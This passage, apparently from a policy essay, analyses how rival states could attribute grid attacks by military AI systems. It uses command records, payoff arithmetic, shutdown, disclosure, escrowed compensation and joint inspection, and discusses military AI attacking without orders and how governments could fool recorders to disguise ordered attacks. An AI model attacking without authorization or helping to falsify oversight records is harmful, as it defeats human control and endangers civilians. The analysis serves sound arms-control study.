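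If China's military AI then disabled an American power grid, Beijing could hardly claim that the AI had acted alone without admitting that its controls had failed. Washington would have to decide whether China had broken its promise or attacked deliberately. The more seriously Washington had taken the promise, the more likely it would be to assume that a person had approved the attack. The two governments could avoid this by also promising to keep records, so that a state whose controls had failed would have some way to show it.

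### When an accepted record becomes an alibi

Besides wrongly rejecting an honest record, State B could accept a misleading one. If rivals routinely accepted command records that show no order, a government could order an attack, keep the order out of the record and blame its AI.

Suppose a government values a successful attack at 10 and would lose 30 if State B retaliated. If State B retaliates unless it sees a clean record, the attack is worthwhile once the government can produce one more than two-thirds of the time. It would expect to lose 8 from the attack if it could do so 40% of the time, and to gain 1 if it could do so 70% of the time. A recorder that is easy to fool may therefore be worse than none if State B trusts its records.

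Such a recorder would also lose value over time. Suppose militaries' AI systems attack other countries 100 times, and ten of these attacks are ordered. With the weaker design, 72 innocent states and four guilty ones produce clean records, so about 5% of clean records are false. If this success leads governments to order 60 more attacks, 28 of the 100 clean records will be false. Innocent states' records would then be less persuasive, even though their equipment had not changed. With the stricter design, the same 60 attacks would leave the false share at about 5%.

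State B can limit the damage by refusing to treat "nobody ordered it" as a complete excuse. A government that faces no consequences for unordered attacks has less reason to keep its AI under control. State B might accept the explanation for a first incident, demand specific repairs, and treat a second attack by the same route much more severely. This would be harsh on a country that was merely incompetent, but State B's hospitals would lose power whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

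Some deliberate attacks would still be tempting. If State A wants the grid down for two hours so that its troops can cross the border, it matters little whether anyone believes the record the next day.

### Compensation, shutdown and joint inspection

State A can do several things that help State B whether or not State B believes the record. The quickest is to shut down the AI, which resembles the 1971 duty to make a stray weapon harmless. State B can see whether the attack traffic stops, though it can't easily tell whether a second copy is on standby. State A also gives up a lot by shutting down the AI if it was protecting State A's own networks, since a government expecting a fight would not want to lose its defences. It gives up much less if the order was for a single attack that has already succeeded.

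State A could then tell State B exactly how the AI got into the grid and which files it left behind. This would help engineers restore power within hours, but State A would lose a route it could have used again. A guilty government might accept that loss after a successful attack, but not if it planned to return. Such a disclosure is therefore closer than an apology to what Jervis calls an index.

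Compensation takes longer. Within days, President Reagan offered payments to the families of the flight 655 victims, without accepting legal responsibility. The United States and Iran did not settle the court case until 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families. The settlement did not require the two governments to agree about the captain's intentions.

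False denials would also be less attractive if State A had to pay whenever its AI did damage, whether or not it had ordered the attack. If the payment were 5 in the earlier example, a government would need a clean record more than 83% of the time for the attack to be worthwhile. State A could deposit the money with State C in advance, so that payment would not depend on State A's willingness to pay after an attack. A rich government might still consider this a reasonable price for disabling a rival's grid.

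Pakistan asked for a joint inspection and did not get one. It would have required India to show a rival how it stores and launches one of its missiles, and State A would object to letting State B's engineers near its AI for the same reason. An agreement made before any attack could limit the inspection to the machine that carried it out, the recorder's seals and the deposited model, with inspectors from State C going in first. State B would learn less than it wanted, but its inspectors could leave the same morning instead of waiting for two angry governments to negotiate access.
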